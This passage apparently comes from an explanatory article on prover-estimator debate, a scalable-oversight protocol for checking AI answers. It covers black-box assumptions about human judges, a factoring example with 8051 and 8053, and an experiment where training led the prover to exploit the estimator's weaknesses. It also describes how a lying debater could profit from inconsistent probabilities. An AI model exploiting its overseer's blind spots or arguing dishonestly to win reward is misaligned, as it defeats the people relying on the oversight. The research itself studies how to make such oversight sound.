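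The proof assumes that all the leaves are different questions, since otherwise one judgement could settle many of them. It also assumes that the checker treats human judgement as a black box, so it can obtain verdicts but has no access to how the judge reaches them.

The numbers 8051 and 8053 show why the second assumption matters. Suppose a checker can only ask whether a particular number from 2 to 89 is a factor. The answers for 8051 and 8053 differ only at 83, so to be 90% reliable, the checker would need at least 71 of the 88 answers. Fermat's test distinguishes the two numbers with about a dozen squarings because it uses a theorem about how division works instead of treating division as a black box.

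Complexity theorists have found much stronger protocols for other problems by opening the black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the same methods would work with people, because someone would have to "read the code" of human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about judges could help, or whether Bob could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice. The test with numbers that the honest debater generates itself tries the second approach, since it relies on both debaters being equally bad at factoring.

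### Training models to play prover-estimator debate

In the experiment by Guan and Hou, training either led the prover to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or produced uninformative debates. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained for up to 100 iterations. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, and each leaf was decided by a majority vote over several checks.

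Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration and the prover only every fifth iteration. This gave the estimator time to adapt to the prover's current strategy, as the theory requires, but training still failed.

In their experiment, Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the Brier score for each subclaim instead of the protocol's own reward, and this difference could matter. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 if the subclaim is true, 0 if it is false). It rewards accurate probabilities for single subclaims, but it doesn't reward the estimator for knowing how the subclaims are connected.

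Their setup also lets the estimator give the subclaims independent probabilities, which would be a serious weakness with range splitting. If the estimator gives the two halves of the range for 8051 independent 50% chances, it implies a 25% chance that 8051 is prime, although it has already put that chance at 0%. The liar can say that the 0% was too low and gain the difference on average, without knowing anything about the factors. She can't do this if Bob can say "exactly one of these is false".

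The models also had trouble with the format. In a comparison run without training, the estimator seemed to get a perfect Brier score of zero in some debates. Guan and Hou found that it had failed to state a valid probability in those debates, so there was nothing to score.

The failure doesn't contradict the theorem, which proves only that a good estimator exists for any given prover. Because the models were so small, the result is weak evidence about what larger ones would learn, although Guan and Hou argue that size alone doesn't explain the failure.

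Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train because honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, but they report no experiments. The protocol requires everyone to agree in advance on an exact rule for how the subclaims support the conclusion, such as a majority vote, because Bob needs that rule to calculate how sensitive Alice's argument is.
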